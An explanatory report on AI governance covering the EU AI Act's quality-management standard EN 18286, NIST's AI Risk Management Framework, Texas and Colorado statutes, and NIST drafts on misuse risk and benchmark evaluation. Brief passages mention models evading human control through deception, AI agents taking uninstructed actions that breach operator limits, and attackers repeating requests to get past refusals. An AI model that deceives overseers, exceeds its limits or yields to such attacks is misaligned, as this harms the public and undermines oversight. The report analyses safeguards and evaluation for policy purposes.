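Article 17 requires a provider to have "a strategy for regulatory compliance". The strategy must include procedures for assessing the system's conformity and for managing changes to it, but the article specifies little else. Inspectors might therefore disagree about whether a two-page memo promising to obey the law is enough.

The October 2025 draft makes the duty much more specific. The provider must first identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems, and review them regularly. It must decide which systems the quality management system covers. The strategy must then address at least the quality management system itself, the Act's essential requirements, monitoring after release, serious incidents and data management. The provider must keep the strategy as documented information.

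For each essential requirement, such as human oversight or accuracy, the provider also has to select a way of complying. The draft allows four, alone or in combination:

- a harmonised standard that the Official Journal has cited
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself
- another standard
- another technical specification or solution, including one that the provider has developed

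The two-page memo would fail this clause, and an inspector could list the missing parts. The screening software's maker would need an entry for each essential requirement. Under "record-keeping" it might name a published standard on logging. Under "accuracy" it might describe its own method, including a test on 5,000 past applications in which wrongful rejection rates may differ by at most three percentage points between age groups.

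The inspector would find it harder to judge the content of the accuracy entry. The company's chosen approach must actually provide compliance with the requirement, but the inspector has to use the rest of the Act to decide whether three percentage points is good enough, and the Act contains no such number. The draft illustrates in-house solutions with a company that makes fall-detection devices and bases its method on an in-depth risk assessment. The example shows what a good justification would rest on, but it doesn't give an acceptable rate of missed falls.

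When EN 18286 was cited, it was also the only cited standard for the Act. Providers had no cited harmonised standard for any of the essential requirements, because JTC 21 was still working on those documents. The presumption therefore applied, at most, to a provider's system for managing compliance. The provider still had to prove that its product was accurate and its remaining risks acceptable. Later citations can fill these gaps.

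The draft does less to clarify other vague terms in Article 17. Under the Act, providers implement the quality management system in proportion to their size, but must keep the necessary rigour and level of protection. The draft's introduction repeats this almost word for word. Smith notes that the draft has no separate requirements for companies of different sizes, although its writers tried to avoid demands unsuitable for small ones. A firm with ten employees will still have to work out how much less paperwork it may produce than a large company.

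### Can a requirement be verifiable without interpreting the law?

Commission officials assess a finished standard against a checklist that the Commission has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The criteria include the following:

- Requirements are consistent with EU law and leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests are reproducible, and suitable for showing compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
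- Requirements concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.
- The standard avoids interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

Article 17 regulates how a company organises its work, so a standard for it can hardly meet the criterion about products. The draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on resources and competence, for example. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so its officials presumably did not apply the criterion literally.

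The conflict between verifiable requirements and the ban on interpretation is harder to resolve. The ban itself is easy to understand, since the courts ultimately interpret EU law and a standards committee has no mandate to do so. The dispute over medical devices arose because ISO 14971 had interpreted a legal phrase in a way that the Commission rejected.

A requirement becomes verifiable only when someone replaces a vague term with something an inspector can observe. A draft standard on risk management would plainly interpret the law if it stated that a difference of one percentage point in wrongful rejections between age groups is "acceptable" under Article 9. The drafters could instead remove the legal term and require providers to keep the difference below one percentage point, measured on at least 5,000 applications. An inspector could check this requirement, and it would no longer be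 presented as an explanation of the Act.

A defender of the checklist could say that this solves the problem, because the standard would offer one sufficient way to comply with Article 9 without defining what the article means. A company with a difference of 1.5 points could still argue that its remaining risk was acceptable, and a court could agree. The distinction matters in practice because it leaves companies free to use other methods and courts free to decide whether those methods comply.

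In practice, however, the presumption would give the rewritten sentence nearly the same effect as an interpretation. A company that stayed below one percentage point could claim to comply with Article 9, and an authority that considered the limit too generous would have to prove it. The drafters would also have had to make the legal judgement that one percentage point satisfies the Act, even though the text no longer said so, because otherwise they would be offering companies an insufficient method.

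Some requirements avoid this difficulty because they involve few value judgements. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and a standard can specify which data to store for each type of event. Engineers may disagree about the best format, but few people would think the choice decides how much harm the public should bear.

Drafters can also make a procedure verifiable while leaving its outcome to the provider. The standardisation request does this for accuracy by calling for standards that ensure an "appropriate" level and require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. An inspector can then check whether a provider has declared a level and reached it, even if no one has decided what "appropriate" means. The request also allows standards to include metrics and suitably defined levels for particular kinds of system "where justified".

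The draft of EN 18286 also relies mostly on procedures, so it can satisfy both criteria fairly well, but only by leaving open the questions on which the law is most vague. For a term such as "acceptable", a committee can either set a limit, which interprets the law, or avoid interpretation by setting none. The Commission would do better to admit that some standards interpret the law, and to explain publicly why it accepts a limit when it cites a standard that sets one.

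### Common specifications as a substitute

The Commission could also write such limits itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal has not cited a suitable standard and is not likely to within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gains a presumption of conformity, just as with a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

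Common specifications would avoid part of the legitimacy problem, since the Commission, a public institution, would make the judgement openly and answer for it. But the Commission has fewer engineers than the companies and research institutes that send experts to JTC 21, and companies may be less willing to accept a rule they didn't help write.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it did not plan to use Article 41 to adopt common specifications, despite its concern about the delays. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering issuing guidance to fill the gaps. Providers could learn from the guidance how the Commission reads the Act, but following it would not give them the presumption of conformity. The Commission said it would reconsider common specifications if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

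### Why frontier models remain outside

Article 40 applies to general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the Official Journal cited a standard for such models, a developer that followed it would be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. For the most capable models, those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

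The current work cannot produce such a standard, because the 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. The draft of EN 18286 mentions general-purpose models once, in the definition of "provider" that it copies from the Act. Its requirements concern AI systems. They do not define the phrase "acceptable risk levels" in OpenAI's framework, or specify when Google DeepMind has enough safeguards to release a model that could help with a cyber attack.

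The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does not fill this gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that codes of practice do not confer a presumption of conformity. If the EU's AI Office doubts that a developer has reduced a risk far enough, the developer cannot argue that following the code shifts the burden of proof to the office.

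EN 18286 may still affect frontier developers indirectly. If the company that sells the screening software builds it on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it needs information about that model for its own tests and records. The draft also has a clause on the supply chain. But the company will probably ask about errors and bias in hiring, not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

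To close the gap, the Commission would first have to issue a new request. Common specifications would also require one, since Article 41 applies only after the Commission has requested a standard. If a standard for frontier models then took as long as EN 18286, a request in January 2027 would lead to a citation in mid-2030. It may take even longer, because JTC 21 could base EN 18286 on decades of experience with quality management in other industries. There is much less agreement on how to measure whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

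## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the laws that refer to it

A US state legislature can give a document on AI risk legal weight by naming it in a statute, without anything like the Commission's review of EN 18286. Colorado named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and Texas named the framework's generative AI supplement. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts before publishing the framework in January 2023. It is free, and organisations of any size or sector can choose whether to use it.

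### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. For harmful events, risk depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, which is close to the definition in the EU's AI Act.

The harm can fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the environment. The company that sells the screening software would therefore list both the bias against older applicants and the possible loss of its largest customer. The definition includes no rule for deciding which matters more.

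The framework then describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data is scarce. According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but the right balance depends on the values at stake. NIST also says people must use judgement to choose the metrics for each characteristic and the "precise threshold values".

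### Definitions borrowed from ISO

NIST took many of its definitions from ISO documents, some of them with changes.

| Term | Meaning in the framework | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
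| Robustness | Ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
| Validation | Confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific use | ISO 9000 |
| Residual risk | Risk that remains after treatment | ISO Guide 73 |
| Risk tolerance | Readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives | Adapted from ISO Guide 73 |

NIST borrowed its definition of "residual risk" from ISO, so the term means the same thing in both organizations' documents, which helps companies that work with both. NIST doesn't define fairness in a sentence, and explains that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ between cultures and applications.

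The definition of "safe" depends heavily on the phrase "under defined conditions". Suppose a model refuses to help with cyber attacks, but a determined user can get around the refusal in a few hours. The model may well count as safe if the developer defines the conditions as ordinary use within its terms of service, but probably not if the conditions include determined attackers. The framework does not specify which conditions a developer has to include, or how likely harm must be before someone is "endangered".

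### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The practical part of the framework has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

- **Govern** covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, training, responsibilities and attitude to risk. It supports the other three functions.
- **Map** establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.
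- **Measure** covers testing the system, tracking its risks and checking whether the tests themselves are any good.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat first, responding to incidents and switching off systems that do not work as intended.

Most subcategories describe a result the organisation should achieve, and few specify how. The whole of Map 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Measure 2.6, on safety, calls for evidence that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

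Together, these two subcategories let an organisation set its own limit and then test against it. Suppose one developer tolerates its model helping with a cyber attack in one of every 1,000 requests, and finds in testing that it helps in one of every 2,000. Another tolerates one in ten and finds one in 20. Both have met the part of Measure 2.6 on residual risk, although the second developer's model helps attackers a hundred times as often.

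Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the framework does not call for this comparison. The screening company could follow the measure just by recording how much more often its software wrongly rejects older applicants.

Organisations can also choose which parts of the framework to use. NIST writes that the actions are not a checklist, and that some users may select only certain categories and subcategories. However, an organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must meet all of that standard's requirements.

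### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Tolerance depends on the context. Laws, industry norms, communities and policymakers can influence it. Organisations should follow any existing rules for their sector or profession. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

NIST's approach works best in fields that already have limits on risk. A hospital can use established patient safety rules, but a frontier AI developer will find few rules on how often a model may help an attacker, so it will mostly have to set its own limit. NIST acknowledges that the framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts because nobody has resolved how to specify a risk tolerance.

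One passage in the framework describes risks that an organisation should not accept. Under this passage, if serious harm is about to happen or already happening, or if "catastrophic risks are present", the organisation should safely stop developing and using the system until it can manage the risks sufficiently. A critic could use this to argue that a developer's risk tolerance is unreasonable if it allows for a catastrophe.

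The passage would still not settle many disputes about frontier models. If any nonzero chance of catastrophe counts as a catastrophic risk, most frontier developers would probably have to stop work. If only a substantial chance counts, somebody has to decide how large a chance is substantial. The developer also has to judge when it can manage the risk "sufficiently" to resume.

The framework explains how to set a limit on acceptable risk but does not set one. If a hospital's contract requires an AI supplier to keep risks "acceptable under the AI RMF" and the two later disagree about what that means, the most relevant evidence may be the tolerance the supplier wrote down for itself. A maximum error rate in the contract would protect the hospital better.

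### Profiles for particular uses

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's examples include hiring and large language models, which many sectors use. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practices and another of the practices it wants, then plan how to move from the first to the second.

The best-known profile is NIST AI 600-1, on generative AI, from July 2024. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. A company that has adopted a chatbot could use it to find problems that a general framework might miss. But a profile for a particular use is based partly on the organisation's own risk tolerance, so it does not normally supply that tolerance.

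NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transport (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), proposes to harmonise the definitions used in AI and infrastructure engineering, and to help operators explain their needs to developers. The profile would address needs such as predictable behaviour and safe failure.

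A profile of this kind could define "safe" more precisely than the general framework does, because infrastructure operators already have expectations about performance and reliability. An electricity company might, for example, require an AI system to hand control to a human within two seconds of a fault. The concept note promises "measurable steps" but doesn't propose any such limits. In April 2026 NIST was still inviting people to help develop the profile.

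### The defence in Texas law

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal effect on a group is not enough by itself to prove an intention to discriminate. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that the law covers only a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers to investigate companies.

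Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under these provisions, though licensing agencies can impose some sanctions. Companies have 60 days after receiving notice to correct a violation. A court can impose a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it considers impossible to correct.

A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or "an internal review process". Only the internal review option depends on a risk management framework. It is available "if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

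The defence is therefore narrower than a general protection for companies that follow NIST. Even a company that follows the profile perfectly does not qualify by this route if it learns of a violation only from the attorney general. Companies do not need to follow a framework if they find the violation by attacking their own system in a test.

The statute separately presumes that a company used reasonable care, unless someone proves otherwise. The company does not have to follow any framework for this presumption to apply.

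### Colorado's repealed equivalent

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have given the AI RMF a larger role. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most businesses using such systems also needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, along with the business's size and the nature of its systems.

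To use the law's defence, a company had to show that it "discovers and cures a violation" through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it "is otherwise in compliance with" one of three things: "the latest version of" the AI RMF "and standard ISO/IEC 42001"; another recognised framework that was "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the law's own requirements; or any framework that the attorney general designated.

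The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the defence and the law's presumptions of reasonable care "strong safe harbors" in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*. No company was ever able to use them. Colorado first postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The AI company xAI then challenged it on constitutional grounds, with support from the US Department of Justice. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

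Colorado's 2024 AI law will not take effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and to offer human review of an unfavourable result where commercially reasonable. It drops the requirement for a risk management programme, does not mention NIST or ISO, and has no defence based on a framework.

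| | Texas, in force | Colorado's 2024 law, repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Document named | NIST's generative AI profile | The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together |
| Alternatives | Another recognised framework | Another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the law, or one the attorney general designates |
| Degree of compliance | "substantially complies" | "in compliance" |
| Must the company correct the violation to use the defence? | The clause does not require it | Yes |
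| Who must prove the defence? | The clause does not specify | The company |

Both legislatures referred to whichever version of NIST's text is newest, so a revision by NIST could change a company's legal position without a vote in the state. According to a notice on the online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), NIST is revising the framework on instructions from the White House.

### Proving compliance without a pass mark

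Suppose the screening company operates in Texas, and its internal review finds that a manager told engineers to lower older applicants' scores because a customer wanted younger staff. The manager's instruction would probably be intentional discrimination under the Texas law. The company corrects the scores, but the attorney general sues anyway, arguing that the harm to rejected applicants cannot be corrected.

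The company would first need evidence, such as dated records of the review, that its internal review discovered the violation. If the company began the review only after the attorney general asked for documents, the result would be harder to predict, because the clause does not specify when the discovery must occur.

The company would then have to show substantial compliance with a framework. NIST's generative AI profile would fit poorly if the software ranks applications without generating text. The company could instead rely on the AI RMF itself, which a court would very likely accept as a nationally recognised framework. It could produce its written tolerance of three percentage points, its bias test results, and a document naming the executive responsible for AI risk.

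The attorney general could answer that the company gave applicants no way to report problems, although Measure 3.3 calls for one. The company could reply that NIST lets users choose among the subcategories. Both would be reading the framework correctly. Because the framework sets no minimum, the judge would have to decide how much of it a company must follow to comply "substantially".

The attorney general could also argue that the company's tolerance of three percentage points is unreasonable. The framework supports the general argument because it calls for a "reasonable" tolerance, but it gives no figure to compare with the company's. Expert witnesses might describe what similar companies do, in which case industry practice would set the limit.

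A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 could make the company's task easier, because it would show that an outside auditor had examined the company's management system. The AI RMF has no certification scheme, so a company that relies on it has to assemble its own proof. The certificate would not prove that three percentage points was reasonable, but a judge might find it more persuasive than the company's own account.

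Colorado's 2024 law would have set a harder test. The company would have had to correct the violation and prove full compliance. Read literally, the law required it to follow both named documents, because it joined them with "and". If the company relied on a different framework, it would also have had to show that the framework was at least substantially equivalent to the statute.

### The price of flexibility

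The framework is easy to adopt because it is flexible. A hospital and a software company can use the same four functions without agreeing on how much harm is acceptable. Texas and Colorado took very different approaches to regulating AI, but both could refer to NIST's work in their laws. This would have been much harder if the framework had set a fixed limit on bias.

Adoption does not show that the framework reduces harm. In the 2023 text, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to its future work. A company can also report that it uses the framework after adopting only the parts it finds convenient.

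Because of this flexibility, a law that cites the framework can leave its own vague terms undefined. Colorado's 2024 law required "reasonable care" and referred companies to the AI RMF, whose guidance was to set a "reasonable" risk tolerance and follow any legal limits. A company that consulted the framework to learn what "reasonable" meant would have found the same word and a reference back to the law.

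This matters less for the defences than it first appears. Colorado's defence covered only violations that a company had found and corrected, so a company could not have used a generous risk tolerance to justify continuing to discriminate. The AI RMF is quite well suited to showing that a company has a working system for finding problems, but much less useful for deciding whether the company may leave a known risk in place, which words such as "acceptable" are supposed to settle.

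The framework may keep some influence in Colorado even without a statutory defence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will look to AI frameworks and standards to show reasonable care. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to describe how they use standards, but it does not define what those standards mean.

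None of these laws uses the AI RMF to decide whether a frontier model's safeguards are adequate. In Texas, a developer is not liable merely because somebody else uses its model in a prohibited way, whether or not the developer follows a framework. A court applying this rule would have no reason to ask how easily the user got past the safeguards. NIST addresses the misuse of frontier models in separate guidance, NIST AI 800-1.

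## NIST's guidance on model misuse and on measuring models

NIST AI 800-1 is the closest thing to a technical standard for frontier developers' safety frameworks. It covers the same decisions as Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies, including when a model has enough safeguards for release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, published two drafts, both titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and January 2025.

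### The term "dual-use foundation model"

The term comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Department of Commerce to produce guidelines on managing the safety of such models. NIST copied the order's definition into both drafts. A dual-use foundation model:

- has learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without labels written by people
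- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
- works in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily do so after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, so the guidance still covers it.

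The last criterion is much harder to apply than the others. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters. They thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks, but that others might disagree. They asked NIST to name some clear cases, for example by including any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluding models that handle only images. NIST left the definition as it was.

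The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) argued that the largest version of ESM3, a 98-billion-parameter protein model, met every criterion even though it can't hold a conversation. The center wanted NIST to state that the guidance covers such models. The second draft of the guidance mentions protein design models as a potential source of risk, but only to explain that they usually have to be measured in other ways.

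The drafts address only deliberate misuse by people, although the definition suggests a wider scope. A model that deceives its developer without anyone asking it to could meet the definition, but neither draft explains how to prevent this. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) took up that problem and defined a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits.

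### Seven objectives, from forecasting to disclosure

Each objective comes with suggested practices, and each practice comes with examples of documents that could show whether the developer carried it out. For example, a company planning a model that will be good at finding software flaws would work towards the following objectives under the second draft.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the company forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what task and with what harm. One profile might concern a criminal gang that breaks into hospital networks. The company estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and keeps the list of profiles, its reasons for thinking the list adequate, and the risk assessments.
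2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The company matches each dangerous capability it expects with measures to reduce the risk, and plans the time and staff it will need. It records how it chose the measures, why they are adequate, and what it will do if tests show that they are not.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if theft would create a serious risk. The company considers both outside attackers and its own employees. It might require two people to approve any access to the model's weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. It documents the evidence about theft and its security measures.
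4. Measure misuse risk. The company tests the model during and after training, and tries to get the best performance out of it, as an attacker would. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The company records its test tasks, results and methods in enough detail for someone to repeat them, along with the red team's goal, expertise, time and success.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. The company adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimates the residual risk, and decides how to release the model. It records the evidence that the safeguards work and its basis for deciding that it had managed the risk adequately.
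6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The company looks for misuse, prepares for incidents, and sets up channels for reporting problems. It also promises not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays people who find flaws. The documents include a summary of its monitoring and its published policies for researchers.
7. Disclose its practices. The company publishes regular transparency reports, shares more detail with other developers where appropriate, and reports misuse to third parties such as incident databases. It documents who receives this information and how it reports incidents.

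This is much more specific than the general AI RMF. An auditor who received these documents could see that the company never considered hospital networks, or that it gave its red team only two days when a gang might spend months. But outsiders might not receive them, because NIST offers the lists for internal records as well as for sharing.

### Tolerable risk and adequate safeguards

Neither draft defines a tolerable level of risk or an adequate safeguard, but several passages come close. The second draft is less demanding in each of them.

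| Question | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is too much? | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | Consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" |
| When may the developer release a model? | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | If it cannot manage the risk adequately, "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed" |
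| What must a red team show? | To conclude that misuse is unlikely, "verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model" | "Evaluate whether an adequately resourced red team can misuse the model" |
| What evidence do safeguards need? | "reliable evidence" of effectiveness before relying on them | "evidence" of effectiveness before relying on them |

The developer sets its own risk tolerance, chooses the red team, and judges whether the evidence is good enough. NIST also lets organisations meet the objectives in whatever manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate". The AI RMF leaves such decisions to the developer too.

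The first draft's sentence on red teams comes closest, in either version, to a test of adequate safeguards. Under it, if a team with a criminal gang's skills, time and information got past the safeguards, the developer could not claim that such a gang was unlikely to misuse the model. Under the second draft, the developer finds out whether the team can succeed but does not have to draw any particular conclusion from the result. The first draft also calls for outside experts independent of the developer, while the second lists independence as one factor to consider.

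NIST also changed the meaning of "margin of safety". Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to a serious cyber attack, and estimates the chance at 0.6%. In the first draft, the margin was the gap between the estimate and the tolerance, here 0.4 percentage points. In the second, it is the gap between the estimate and the risk the developer anticipates in the real world. If the developer anticipates a risk of 0.9% because attackers will learn new techniques, the margin is 0.3 points. Allowing for underestimates is sensible, but an outsider can't judge whether 0.9% is low enough without knowing the developer's limit, and the second draft drops the practice for setting one.

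### What else changed in the second draft

A new appendix on measurement in the second draft classifies tests by features such as the model's surroundings, the grading method, the role of humans, and the similarity to real misuse. A quiz on computer security takes few resources to run but is not much like a real attack, while an authorised attempt to break into a working system is close to one. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. A poor result on an easy task can be good evidence that a model is harmless, but a high quiz score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

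Two further appendices apply the guidance, one to chemical and biological weapons and the other to cyber attacks. The first recommends that analysts of uplift studies look closely at the most successful participants, since a model that helps the average person only slightly may help a few people a great deal. It also suggests "safe proxy" tasks, such as making a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. The Johns Hopkins center had asked for this kind of test because checking a biological model's designs in a laboratory could mean making a deadly virus.

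A new section assigns roles to others in the supply chain, including cloud companies, websites that host models, app stores, outside evaluators, government agencies and the public. A cloud company can protect a model's weights, for instance, and a hosting site can ban harmful uses in its terms of service. The first draft mentioned some of these groups but gave them little to do.

NIST also changed its treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the revision as supporting "proportional application" to developers of these models. The second draft does not advise against releasing weights, but it suggests that a developer might first offer a model through its own servers and observe the effects, because it can hardly withdraw weights that people have already copied.

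Open developers may benefit most from the second draft's emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. This measure has a weakness, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises attackers' success rate by two percentage points over the previous model, each can call its contribution small, although the total increase is 20 points.

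### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called it an "important first step" towards voluntary best practices. Other commenters wanted substantial changes, and the most important disagreement concerned thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues complained that NIST used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" without defining them, apparently as synonyms. They proposed defining a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a 1% annual chance of a serious attack. They would define a capability threshold as a limit on what a model can do before it needs particular safeguards, such as completing a certain simulated attack without help.

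They wanted capability thresholds to guide release decisions. They argued that estimates of risk are still unreliable, whereas a developer can test for a capability fairly directly. Risk thresholds would mainly help developers set the capability thresholds. Several developers' safety frameworks already worked this way.

NIST removed the practice on setting thresholds without listing the removal among its key updates, and it did not add a practice on capability thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) then asked NIST to recommend that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before they measure risk. The order matters because a company that sees its results first can choose a limit that its model already meets.

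Both groups wanted each developer to commit to its own limit in advance, which would have let outsiders check whether the company kept to it. Neither asked NIST to set one number for the whole industry. Risk estimates are too unreliable for a single estimate to decide a release, but that is a poor reason to drop limits altogether, since GovAI had offered NIST a kind that is easier to measure.

Commenters had more success with other requests. The policy institute IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended organising the objectives around a model's life cycle, and NIST added a diagram relating the objectives to the stages of that cycle. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk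 for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after release, which the second draft includes. It also asked for guidance on misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems, which the second draft's practices do not address.

GovAI also recommended that developers of the most capable models write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft calls for some parts of a safety case, such as a justification of the safeguards, but not for a single document that connects them. A developer can therefore document every step well without explaining why the steps together are enough.

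### The weight of an unfinished draft

NIST had not published a final version of AI 800-1 by early December 2026, almost two years after the second draft. Comments on that draft closed on 15 March 2025.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft appeared, so the definition of "dual-use foundation model" now comes from an order no longer in force. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes this change in terminology.

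A draft can still have practical effects. A developer can follow it, and a customer can write the January 2025 text into a contract. NIST cites AI 800-1 in a later draft on benchmarks. An expert witness could use AI 800-1 to show what specialists considered sensible at the time. If a developer released a model without any red-teaming and a criminal then misused the model, the draft would be evidence that the developer should have known to do it.

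But the developer could reasonably answer that NIST published the text to collect comments and could have changed any part of it. Even a final version would be voluntary, and the draft says that some practices may not suit every context. In Texas, where the statutory defence requires a "recognized" risk management framework, a company would be safer relying on the finished AI RMF or NIST's generative AI profile than on the draft. The draft is most useful as a list of questions that a careful developer should be able to answer.

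### What makes an evaluation rigorous?

NIST has since concentrated on measurement. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, which a computer usually grades. The draft helps clarify phrases such as "rigorous evaluation", which companies often use without explanation.

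NIST's guidance on measuring models divides the work into three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to learn and choose suitable benchmarks. They then design and run the test, recording settings such as the number of attempts at each question, and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the uncertainty, share details of the test, and limit their claims to what the results support. A customer can cite this guidance if a developer announces "rigorous testing" but can't explain why it chose its benchmark or how uncertain the score is.

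Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) made the main criticism, that the draft paid too much attention to what models can do and too little to how reliably they do it. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They recommended running each task several times, rewording the instructions, and reporting the worst failures as well as the average.

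Two models can get the same score in a single test run but pose different misuse risks. In a hypothetical example, each refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. The first always fails on the same ten, so its developer can find and fix them. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request at each attempt. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who repeats a request 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of getting an answer.

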